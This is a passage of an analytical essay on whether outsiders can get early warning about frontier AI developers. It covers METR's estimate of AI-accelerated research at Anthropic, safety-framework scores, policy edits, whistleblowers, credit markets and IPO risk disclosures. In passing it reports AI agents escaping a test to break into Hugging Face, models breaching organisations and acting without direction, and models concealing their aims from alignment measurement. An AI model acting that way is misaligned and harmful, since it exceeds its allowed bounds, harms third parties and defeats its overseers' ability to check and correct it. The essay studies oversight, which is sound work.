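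METR's estimate for October is close to the result that Redwood thought unlikely. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. By Redwood's conversion, this would take slightly more than a fourfold gain in labour. The two estimates concern different months and models, so they don't contradict each other. Still, outsiders who rightly dismissed a twelvefold gain for the whole company may have been wrong to dismiss a smaller but still large one.

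thezvi draws a harsher lesson. People with inside information had been warning for months that it pointed to rapid progress, so nobody should have been surprised when METR's staff saw the same information and came to a similar view. That is a fair criticism of anyone who ignored the warnings. But the warnings gave no reliable number, and a regulator could hardly have acted on them without one.

### Why the public series could miss a change

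An index that tracks the best released model from any company can hide changes at a single company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that the 2024 acceleration happened at OpenAI, which then led the field. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement roughly doubled too. Anthropic went from trailing to leading, while the trend in the best score barely changed.

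Nostalgebraist also points out that Anthropic's change is visible in the ordinary ECI, without any internal models. An outsider who had plotted each company separately, rather than relying on the headline trend, could have seen that Anthropic had sped up, but not why.

Even then, a change in slope takes time to detect. If a company goes from 15 to 29 points a year, its models are only about 3.5 points above the old trend after three months. One unusually large model could produce that gap without a lasting change in the rate of progress. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued as before.

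The unreleased models made that argument harder to make. METR dated them by when most Anthropic employees could use them, and the newest continued the faster trend. According to Infobae, METR said its estimate was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku report because it included these models.

However, the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. The LessWrong user dprkay notes that two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the current rate. In dprkay's fit, which leaves out the mid-sized Sonnet models, a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matches the data quite well. Access to unreleased models gave METR a better reason to believe the change would last, but the result wasn't completely different from what the public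 models showed.

### Would the speed-up have happened without AI?

Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that other causes, such as a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough, might have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted this long.

Nostalgebraist's comparison with OpenAI casts doubt on this. OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in 2024 and stayed there, and nobody attributes that to help from AI agents, which were not yet good enough. The usual explanation is large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, and Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. A lasting speed-up is therefore not enough to show that AI caused it.

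This objection fits part of METR's account, since METR also believes other factors mattered a lot in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has sustained the faster pace in 2026. Settling it would take data on how much Anthropic gained from reinforcement learning and from better algorithms in each period, and how the use of AI changed between them. METR saw data on these subjects, but the published report gives no estimates of algorithmic progress and no breakdown by stage of training.

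The finding also covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that can be graded. Much research is less clearly defined, and in its June paper Anthropic described large gaps in performance when Claude has to use judgment in choosing goals. A model can run ten experiments in an afternoon and still be poor at choosing which are worth running. If that choice is what limits progress, a doubling on benchmarks could overstate the real gain.

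The error could also go the other way, since METR notes that AECI has sometimes understated how fast models' real-world effects were growing. Some growth rates also seem to have risen further in recent months, and researchers described early signs of AI making autonomous contributions. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress within 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, so it has little confidence in this conclusion.

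Public tests may not settle the matter soon, because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated (the best models already solve most of the tasks). METR has the same difficulty with its own tests of public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

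### What the redactions prevent

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had and say whether a conclusion depended on the redacted information. METR's published table lists evidence it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

These gaps affect some of METR's conclusions more than others. Readers can inspect the benchmark trend and fit other lines to it, as dprkay did, but they cannot similarly check the 80% that METR attributes to AI or the conclusion that computing power was not the cause. METR admits that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine them. Someone else with the same evidence might well have reached a different number.

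Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

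This is a good argument against publishing the methods, but it doesn't justify withholding the evidence from everyone outside Anthropic and METR. Anthropic could show the evidence to a second assessor under the same secrecy rules, and that assessor could report whether the 80% estimate holds up. thezvi would go further and have Congress subpoena the company for the full report.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

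Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". By the time Anthropic reaches it, Rodriguez explains, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions in the version of July 2026:

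- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
- The speed-up is plausibly attributable to AI that automates research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold. METR responded on 5 November with a second document, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by then. The two judgments are consistent because the threshold is an early warning, not the point at which a catastrophe becomes likely.

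Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. She concludes from the public version that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. By then, Anthropic had shifted its position a little, writing in the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the policy, which refers to the fastest sustained rate of progress. METR instead compared recent progress with an average rate before October 2025, which it warns may have been unusually low. If Anthropic had once sustained a hypothetical 18 points a year instead of 15, the present 29 points would be 1.6 times the earlier rate, well short of a doubling.

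The second condition is also ambiguous. If AI has to account for the whole doubling, METR's central estimate falls just short, because 80% of the increase gives a factor of only about 1.8. If it is enough that progress has doubled and AI is plausibly the main reason, the same estimate meets the condition. Cotra's summary fits the second reading better, since "plausibly" is a weaker standard than proof. METR's figures are too uncertain to distinguish 1.8 from 2.

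Cotra's conclusion is therefore reasonable but not certain. Given the threshold's purpose, Anthropic should probably act as if it had crossed it. That risks strengthening its security and monitoring a few months early, but waiting for clear evidence risks doing so too late.

McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research. He did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including how it measures up to the policy and what new safety and security measures it is taking.

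## What can outsiders learn early from public information?

Outsiders without access to a developer can still read what it publishes and listen to the people who leave it. Some groups score developers on their published policies and promises. Others watch for changes, such as an edited policy, a resignation or a lawsuit.

### How a policy becomes a score

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, taken from risk management in industries with decades of practice, such as aviation and nuclear power. A researcher scored each company on each criterion from 0% to 100% and recorded the quotations and reasons behind the score.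 A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may". Two more researchers then checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

On the criterion for external audits, for example, Anthropic's framework scored 75%, which on the study's scale means that it covers the criterion well, with minor gaps. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for promising annual external audits and outside advice on its assessments. OpenAI scored 50% because it promised outside checks of its security and safeguards but no audit of whether it follows its framework. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each scored 10% for mentioning outside expertise without committing to an audit.

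The researchers then weighted the scores and combined them into four areas that count equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in these areas, which averages to 34%. If external audits made up a tenth of the governance score (an invented weight), raising Anthropic's audit score from 75% to 90% would add 1.5 points to its governance score and less than 0.4 points to its total. One important promise hardly changes the total, so the score for the audit criterion is more useful to a reader who cares about audits.

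It helps to read the quotation behind a score as well. Anthropic got its 75% for a check on whether staff follow procedures, which it could pass even if its safeguards don't work. G42's first place also calls for some caution, because Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, which had helped write G42's framework. They disclose this.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler method. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight promises to the US government. Wang and colleagues turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. For each question, a company got a point if its own publications showed it had done what it promised.

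A zero in this study can mean that the company did nothing or that it published nothing. For example, 11 of the 16 companies got no points for protecting their models' weights, but a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Wang and colleagues also excluded press reports and leaks. They considered this fairer, but it means companies control their own scores.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgment. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, collected evidence on nine companies, including press reports and survey answers, and organized it under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded each company from A to F in six areas, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades but keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot trace a grade back to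 its reasons as they can with Stelling and colleagues' scores. Two of the indicators record whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence for now. These measure the company's cooperation with the institute and its opinions, which are weak evidence of how safe its models are.

The rankings differ because the studies measure different things. Stelling and colleagues score Meta higher than Google DeepMind (21% to 20%) because Meta's framework makes more explicit promises. The index, which also considers testing and research, gives Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+.

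### How old is the evidence?

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the latest edition of the index on 7 July, about five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence. The other two studies used older material:

| Study | Scores | Latest evidence | Published | Age at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | OpenAI 83%, Apple 13%, average 53% | 31 December 2024 | August 2025 | 7 to 8 months |
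| Stelling and colleagues | Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8%, median 18% | Anthropic's policy of May 2025; xAI's of August 2025 | December 2025 | About 7 months for Anthropic, 4 for xAI |
| Future of Life Institute | Anthropic C+; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral F | 3 June 2026 | July 2026 | About 5 weeks |

Anthropic's May 2025 policy was still in force when Stelling and colleagues scored it. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic's total score of 34% still includes a score of 50% for that promise.

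The index became outdated faster. Its reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, mainly for its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. Four days after Axios reported the grades, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The grade could still be a fair judgment of how widely OpenAI tests its models, since the attack began in a test that OpenAI failed to contain. The reviewers had also advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before broad internal use begins. That was good advice, but following it might not have prevented the attack, because only a few staff were using the prototype.

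Ratings can show early which promises companies have not made. All twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored 0% on letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference. In talks about ten months later, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed with evaluators over control of publication. A reader of the study could have predicted that dispute, but not its outcome.

### Edits to published policies

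Outsiders can see a policy change the day it appears if someone has kept the old version. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks such changes at the major developers. In the group's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher calls Anthropic's February rewrite the most important case because it shows that a company can weaken its own rules, a failure that current laws cannot address.

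The rewrite also gave outsiders a rare view of the company's incentives. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had put Anthropic under enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, since admitting them could have forced a costly slowdown. He added that he did not believe this pressure had led to unreasonable decisions. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that the company could not bind itself while competitors raced ahead.

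Other developers made quieter changes. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework and found that the company had removed a number from one of its thresholds. The old version referred to AI research accelerating to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate, and the new one refers only to a substantial acceleration. An assessor who measured a doubling at Google DeepMind, as METR roughly did at Anthropic, would find it harder to show that the company had crossed the new threshold. The company also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function".

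xAI's February 2025 draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the hacking thresholds, and in August xAI published a final framework without them. The draft also committed xAI to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but the final version says it "may" do so.

An edit shows only what a company now promises, so the sequence at xAI may be less bad than it looks. A company may have learned that a threshold was badly chosen, or it may have strengthened its internal rules while shortening the public text. Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders usually can't tell these cases apart without an explanation. Anthropic published a long explanation of its changes, but Google DeepMind and xAI gave no clear reasons for theirs.

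Outsiders may also be watching the wrong document. Shortly before a California law on safety frameworks took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed policy to comply with it. According to Gallagher, this new policy was legally binding but contained no firm safeguards, while Anthropic's more detailed scaling policy was voluntary. Someone who compared only versions of the scaling policy would have missed this.

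### Watchdogs and lawsuits

A watchdog can also compare a company's releases with its rules, sometimes within days. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, Google first pointed to those of the older model, then said it had done more, which showed the update was safe to launch. A week after the release, Google published Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher infers that the Deep Think update was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

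The group's clearest case concerns xAI, whose final framework barred the release of any model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model.

The complaint against OpenAI depends more on interpretation. In February, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable at hacking, and the Midas Project argues that this should have triggered safeguards to stop the model from acting against OpenAI's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording of the requirement was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. It admitted that it has no robust way to test for that ability. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler found the wording clear.

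These complaints show whether a company follows its written rules. A company can break a rule without making a model dangerous, or follow a rule that is too weak to make it safe. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules and has no reason to publicise when a developer does well, so the number of complaints is a poor guide to how common breaches are.

Lawsuits usually come later. On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in California. The incidents described at the start of the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) were already public. Two of the press reports it cites on individual incidents appeared 50 days before the suit, and another, about a false tip that an Anthropic model gave to the Philadelphia police, appeared 31 days before. The complaint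 also mentions reports that developers were investigating thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events. Because these events were still under investigation, the figure is not a count of confirmed attacks. A lawsuit can still produce new evidence if the court orders the companies to hand over internal documents, but that takes time.

### Departures, letters and whistleblowers

People who leave a developer can describe things that no published document shows. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI's safety culture was broken. NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit* reports that he had overseen the safety reports on 12 launches. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which Robinson writes that in three and a half years he never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience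 of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. An outside assessor could check this claim by looking at whom OpenAI has hired.

Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's criticism correct, which makes it more credible. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reported the company's reply that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. The criticism and the reply can both be true, since a company may stop dangerous work and still lack people who know how to prevent accidents.

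Robinson's essay gave no early warning of the attack. Employees often speak publicly only once they have decided to leave, perhaps long after they first noticed a problem.

Departures without such detail are easy to overinterpret. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 16 February 2026) reported that safety researchers had left OpenAI and Anthropic within the past week with public warnings. Later that month, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. People quit for many reasons, and nothing public shows that these researchers left because of the coming change, though their departures could look like advance notice in hindsight.

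Open letters mostly show how widely people share a worry. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, about two months before Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. Readers might have seen from the letter that opinion in the industry was moving, but they could not have learned from it whether any particular model was dangerous.

The timing of a letter can also mislead. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a statement about Anthropic's risk-taking that has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. The statement came out on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's stock-market debut. The date was good for getting attention, but it is little evidence of when the risk arose. The Center for AI Safety led the campaign and also publishes the newsletter that carried this account.

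A whistleblower's lawsuit can reveal particular decisions, but slowly. Devin Kim, an early engineer at xAI, claims that the company dismissed him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns. He sued about nine months later, in June 2026. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, he also alleges that a co-founder tried to misrepresent test results to avoid an audit required by EU law when xAI released a coding model. Outsiders could not have learned this from xAI's publications. But these are allegations by someone seeking damages, and neither xAI nor its owner SpaceX had commented when the article appeared.

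Anonymous warnings can come much sooner, because they come from people who still work at the company. *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 26 November 2026) relayed an Axios report that staff at both developers feared their newest internal models were too powerful to use safely and accused management of putting the race ahead of safety. Readers cannot judge how many employees share this view or what they have seen. METR's team inside Anthropic is better placed to find out, because it can ask the staff.

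### Have formal findings confirmed the signals?

In two cases, outsiders could see a policy change months before an independent group reported it. xAI weakened its framework in August 2025, and Stelling and colleagues documented this in December. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute reported in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned such promises. Both findings rest on public documents, so they confirm that the wording changed but give little evidence of what the companies did internally.

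METR's November review questioned Anthropic's claim to be below its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The review is stronger evidence because METR had seen non-public material. Karnofsky's account had given outsiders reason to examine this kind of judgment months earlier. But he was describing pressure under the old policy, and METR's review does not show that pressure influenced Anthropic's claim.

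There seems to be no documented case of an assessor with inside access confirming a specific claim by a departing employee, a whistleblower or a watchdog. Gallagher reports no formal finding on any of the Midas Project's complaints. The closest example is insiders' warnings about fast progress at Anthropic, but they were too vague for METR to confirm.

There also seems to be no documented case of a formal finding refuting such an alarm. The Deep Think complaint may be a partial exception. If Google's additional evaluations were sound, the model was safe to launch and Google's only fault was not publishing them in time. But no outsider is known to have checked them.

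Nobody can say how often these warnings are false. Many are too vague to be proved wrong, and until 2026 almost nobody outside the developers had the access to test them.

### Why silence is weak evidence of safety

Companies choose what to include in their public documents, and staff who give warnings may not dare to say everything they know. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. For the first time, xAI did not respond, and its grade fell from D to F. The lower grade may have been right, but the reviewers had less information about xAI than before.

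An invented example shows how little can be learned from the silence of staff. Suppose that 20 of 100 companies have a serious hidden problem. Staff speak out at 30% of the companies with a problem and, mistakenly, at 10% of the others:

| | Serious problem | No serious problem | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff speak out | 6 | 8 | 43% |
| Staff stay silent | 14 | 72 | 16% |

A warning raises the estimated chance of a problem from 20% to 43%, while silence lowers it only to 16%. If fear of dismissal halves the number of warnings in both groups, a warning still means a 43% chance, but silence now means 18%, close to the original 20%. In practice, fear may be most likely to silence the people with the strongest evidence, because they have the most confidential material to be accused of leaking, and warnings would then become less informative too.

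OpenAI's staff have some reason to be afraid. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in simultaneous meetings. Wiblin reports in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the three said OpenAI gave each of them a different, weak reason and later mentioned a bigger breach of trust without explaining it. The Wall Street Journal linked the dismissals to an investigation of leaks. OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason, since leaks can expose real secrets. But colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, and some will probably say less to journalists and perhaps to assessors.

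Outsiders can infer somewhat more from employees' silence at a company that protects critics. In Stelling and colleagues' study, Anthropic scored 90% on such protections, for anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and a promise not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI scored 25%. But these scores, too, measure only promises. xAI scored 75% for the whistleblower protections in its August 2025 framework, and Kim says the company dismissed him the following month.

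## Do prices, insurers and forecasts warn earlier than assessors?

Investors, insurers and gamblers lose money if they notice trouble late, so their prices might reveal a developer's problems before an assessor reports them. Researchers have found that prices in credit markets often move before credit ratings change. Nobody has shown the same for AI, where there are good reasons to expect a weaker signal.

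### Credit ratings and the market's own opinion

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The three big agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, give letter grades. Grades of BBB− or higher (Baa3 at Moody's) are called investment grade, and lower grades are called junk. Like an assessor inside an AI company, an agency can obtain information that other outsiders never see.

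The market's opinion shows in two prices. A bond spread is the extra yearly return that investors want for lending to a company instead of a safe government. A credit default swap (CDS) works like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a yearly premium, also called a spread, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. Leaving out what the seller charges for bearing the risk,

yearly spread ≈ yearly probability of default × share of the loan lost in a default.

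If a default would cost lenders 60% of their money, a spread of 1.2% implies a 2% chance of default each year, and a spread of 6% implies a 10% chance. The spread can change with every trade, while a rating changes only when the agency revises it.

To find out whether credit ratings or credit default swap (CDS) spreads move first, researchers take many downgrades, count the date of each as day zero, and check whether spreads were already rising in the weeks before. Several studies, including *The relationship between credit default swap spreads, bond yields* (Hull, Predescu and White, 2004), found that the CDS market anticipates rating changes to some degree, especially downgrades.

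If CDS prices already reflect the bad news about a company, a downgrade should surprise fewer people. *Are Credit Ratings Still Relevant?* (Chava, Ganduri and Ornthanalai, 2012) tested this using rating changes from 1998 to 2007. It found that a company's shares reacted significantly less to a downgrade once CDS contracts on its debt had started trading. Shares also reacted less at companies with traded CDS than at companies without, but this comparison is weaker because companies with CDS are probably larger and more closely watched.

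Some of the market's lead may come from the agencies themselves. An agency often announces a review before it lowers a rating, and traders react to the announcement. A spread that rises only then is ahead of the downgrade, but it is following the agency's own warning.

### Enron

The American energy company Enron published bad third-quarter results in mid-October 2001, and news of its accounting tricks came out over the following weeks. On 8 November it disclosed that it had overstated its earnings by more than half a billion dollars since 1997. According to the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rating the Raters*, the share price dropped to $8.41 that day, but the credit rating agencies kept Enron at investment grade for another 20 days. A share cost just over a dollar when Moody's and S&P cut Enron to junk on 28 November, and the company went bankrupt four days later.

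Investors reacted to Enron's admissions faster than the rating agencies did, but they hadn't discovered the fraud either. Fitch told the Senate that Enron's market value had increased dramatically over several years while its rating stayed at BBB+. The share price could have given someone reason to distrust the rating in November 2001, but it gave no warning in 2000 that the accounts were unreliable.

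Professional analysts did worse than prices at warning about Enron. According to the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), all 15 analysts who covered the company at major Wall Street firms recommended its shares when the news broke, and ten still did three weeks later. Their employers wanted Enron's investment banking business.

S&P blamed Enron's deceit and cited studies showing that its ratings had a very good record overall, Insurance Times reported. Senate staff answered that the rating agencies had not asked probing questions and had paid too little attention to accounting irregularities.

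The agencies have a better defence: ratings are supposed to be stable, long-term assessments. Many laws use them to limit what pension funds, insurers and money-market funds may hold. If ratings followed every swing in prices, funds would have to sell bonds after a bad week and could buy them back after a good one.

Prices also raise false alarms. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 companies are heading for a downgrade. Spreads jump at 16 of them and at 98 of the other 980, so only 14% of the jumps point to a real problem. A jump justifies a closer look, but a pension fund that sold after every jump would mostly sell sound bonds.

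### What carries over to AI

Credit markets have therefore been shown to warn earlier than official assessors, but credit is an easy case. Traders are trying to predict their own losses, and a credit default swap pays out on exactly the event they are predicting. Companies also publish audited accounts, and there are enough downgrades to study statistically. A dangerous AI model, by contrast, may mostly harm people other than its investors, the evidence is usually secret, and no widely traded contract pays out when a model escapes its test environment.

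Credit markets are only beginning to cover frontier developers. SpaceX, which owns xAI, sold $20 billion of bonds soon after it listed in June 2026, and the three main credit rating agencies rated it between BBB and BBB+ or the equivalent, according to GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI*. Banks have reportedly lobbied the agencies to give Anthropic and OpenAI investment-grade ratings too.

These ratings and spreads reflect a developer's ability to repay its debts. If its model becomes much better at hacking, the developer may become both more dangerous and more creditworthy, because customers pay for the same abilities. A developer that is short of money may still cut its safety tests or rush a release. Spreads could plausibly give early warning of such a shortage, but nobody has tested whether they do.

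### What a share price leaves out

Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta have been listed for many years. SpaceX listed in June and Anthropic on 19 November. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each (WLRN, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026) and was worth $2.01 trillion when trading began (The Korea Times, *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records*, 2026). OpenAI is still private. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public share price that could have given a warning.

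Even if investors were perfectly informed, a company's share price would reflect only what shareholders stand to lose. Suppose a new model gives a company worth $2 trillion a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $500 billion of damage to others, and that courts would make the company pay $50 billion of it. The expected harm is $5 billion, but shareholders' expected loss is only $500 million. That is 0.025% of the company's value, too small a change to spot among ordinary price movements.

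Market prices give no warning of the very worst outcomes, such as human extinction. An investor who expects extinction gains nothing from selling early, because no one would survive to spend the money.

An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* describes rogue AI as a growing operational risk, which can affect investors through legal liability and tighter regulation. So a share price should react more to a breach that angers a government than to an equally dangerous one that nobody can sue over.

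A danger can even raise a developer's share price. For example, assessors worry about the speed-up that METR found in Anthropic's research, but investors may see it as a reason to buy.

Most price movements have nothing to do with safety, so it can be a mistake to read a fall as a safety warning. The Nasdaq index fell more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's listing, and an analyst quoted by WLRN attributes recent sell-offs of AI shares to fears of a bubble and doubts about returns on investment.

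### Do investors price AI risk at all?

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, asked whether investors demand a higher return for holding shares that are sensitive to news about AI risk. The study began with 7,787 articles on AI risk that The Wall Street Journal published between 2016 and 2025. A statistical model sorted them into recurring topics, which Shen matched to an existing list of seven kinds of AI risk. Four kinds produced a usable daily measure of news coverage:

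- privacy and security;
- misinformation;
- misuse by malicious actors;
- socioeconomic and environmental harm.

For each share, Shen estimated a beta (β), which measures how strongly the share's return moves with unexpected changes in news coverage of one kind of risk. The study then compared returns across shares. In simplified form,

average return = reward for other known risks + λ × β,

where λ is the price of the risk. If λ is zero, investors want no compensation for this exposure.

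Only the misinformation measure had a λ that reliably differed from zero. The estimate was positive and statistically significant in all 30 versions of the main regression test. A portfolio that bought the shares most sensitive to this measure and sold the least sensitive ones earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than standard risk models explain, or about 6 to 7% a year.

However, this measure peaks mainly when newspapers cover policy, such as the EU AI Act, US executive orders and voluntary commitments by technology companies. Shen concludes that investors probably care about how clear the rules are. The peaks follow announcements by governments and companies, so a government can hardly use them as an early warning.

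More importantly for early warning, the study produced no usable measure of the seventh kind of risk on its list, which covers failures and unsafe behaviour of AI systems. Shen therefore could not test whether investors price the danger of agents that break out of their tests. The data also end in December 2025, before the incidents of 2026.

Even if there were no risk premium, investors might still take accidents into account. They can protect themselves against trouble at one company by holding shares in many, so they may want no extra return for that risk and still sell the company's shares on bad news. The incidents at Google and Meta would allow a first test. Google's happened in May and became public in September, so a researcher could check whether Alphabet's shares did unusually badly in between. But Alphabet is so large that the effect of one incident would probably be too small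 to see.

For now, it is plausible that share prices give earlier warning than assessors of incidents that cost the developer a lot of money, but the claim is unsupported for everything else.

### What companies tell their investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must first file a prospectus, called an S-1, that lists its risks. Anthropic's became public on 26 October. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts the risk section at 93 pages, while NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* puts it at 97 and cites a count of 37 for SpaceX.

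Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026). It also says that misbehaviour by models it uses internally could undermine its safety research, and that its ability to measure its models' alignment may decline because they have become better at concealing their aims. Protos' *Anthropic goes public in one of the largest IPOs ever* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its models have already misbehaved, "including by taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed".

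Readers disagree about how frank Anthropic's S-1 is about risk. Nolan calls it perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures from any company going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary and plays down the danger quite a lot. Both can be right, since other companies disclose even less.

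The prospectus added little to what the public already knew about the models' behaviour. In 2025 Hobbhahn had described models that recognise tests, and 88 days before the filing Anthropic had announced that its models had breached three organisations. Investors can also sue a company that leaves out a serious risk, so its lawyers have a reason to list every danger they can think of, and the resulting list doesn't show which dangers are likely.

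Anthropic's remark that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration could count as an early signal. If the remark was already in the version of 26 October, the public could read it ten days before METR's review of the same question. But METR had been studying the speed-up since August, so Anthropic may already have known METR's view when it filed.

Changes between filings might become more useful than the first filing, though not every change means something. Protos noticed that an amended version started using the term "super intelligence", but this was because an executive order tells federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence".

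Other large companies disclose much less. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined the 100 largest listed companies in the world and a random 100 of the next 900. They searched 539 public documents for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Of the top 100 companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. They estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with an interval from 54% to 70%.

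Companies that develop general-purpose AI acknowledged familiar risks more often than unusual ones, with 85% acknowledging discrimination and 15% misalignment. Saeri and colleagues drew their sample in December 2025 and left out Anthropic and OpenAI, which were both unlisted then. Including Anthropic's prospectus would probably have raised the misalignment figure.

A company's disclosures may also not reflect how it manages a risk. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, tried to separate substance from empty phrases in 9,821 annual reports by British listed companies. In 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% did so substantively, which they defined as giving a specific mechanism and concrete measures. Only seven reports in the whole collection disclosed a harm that AI had caused. A language model did most of the sorting, and its agreement with a human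 reader was only moderate on finer questions, so the 4.3% is a rough estimate.

The same data show how slowly annual reports respond. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The share of reports that mention AI risk rose from 4.8% in 2022 to 9.8% in 2023, and jumped to 30.4% only in 2024. At that speed, annual reports cannot warn earlier than an assessor who publishes within weeks, and neither study suggests that they do.

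### What insurers know

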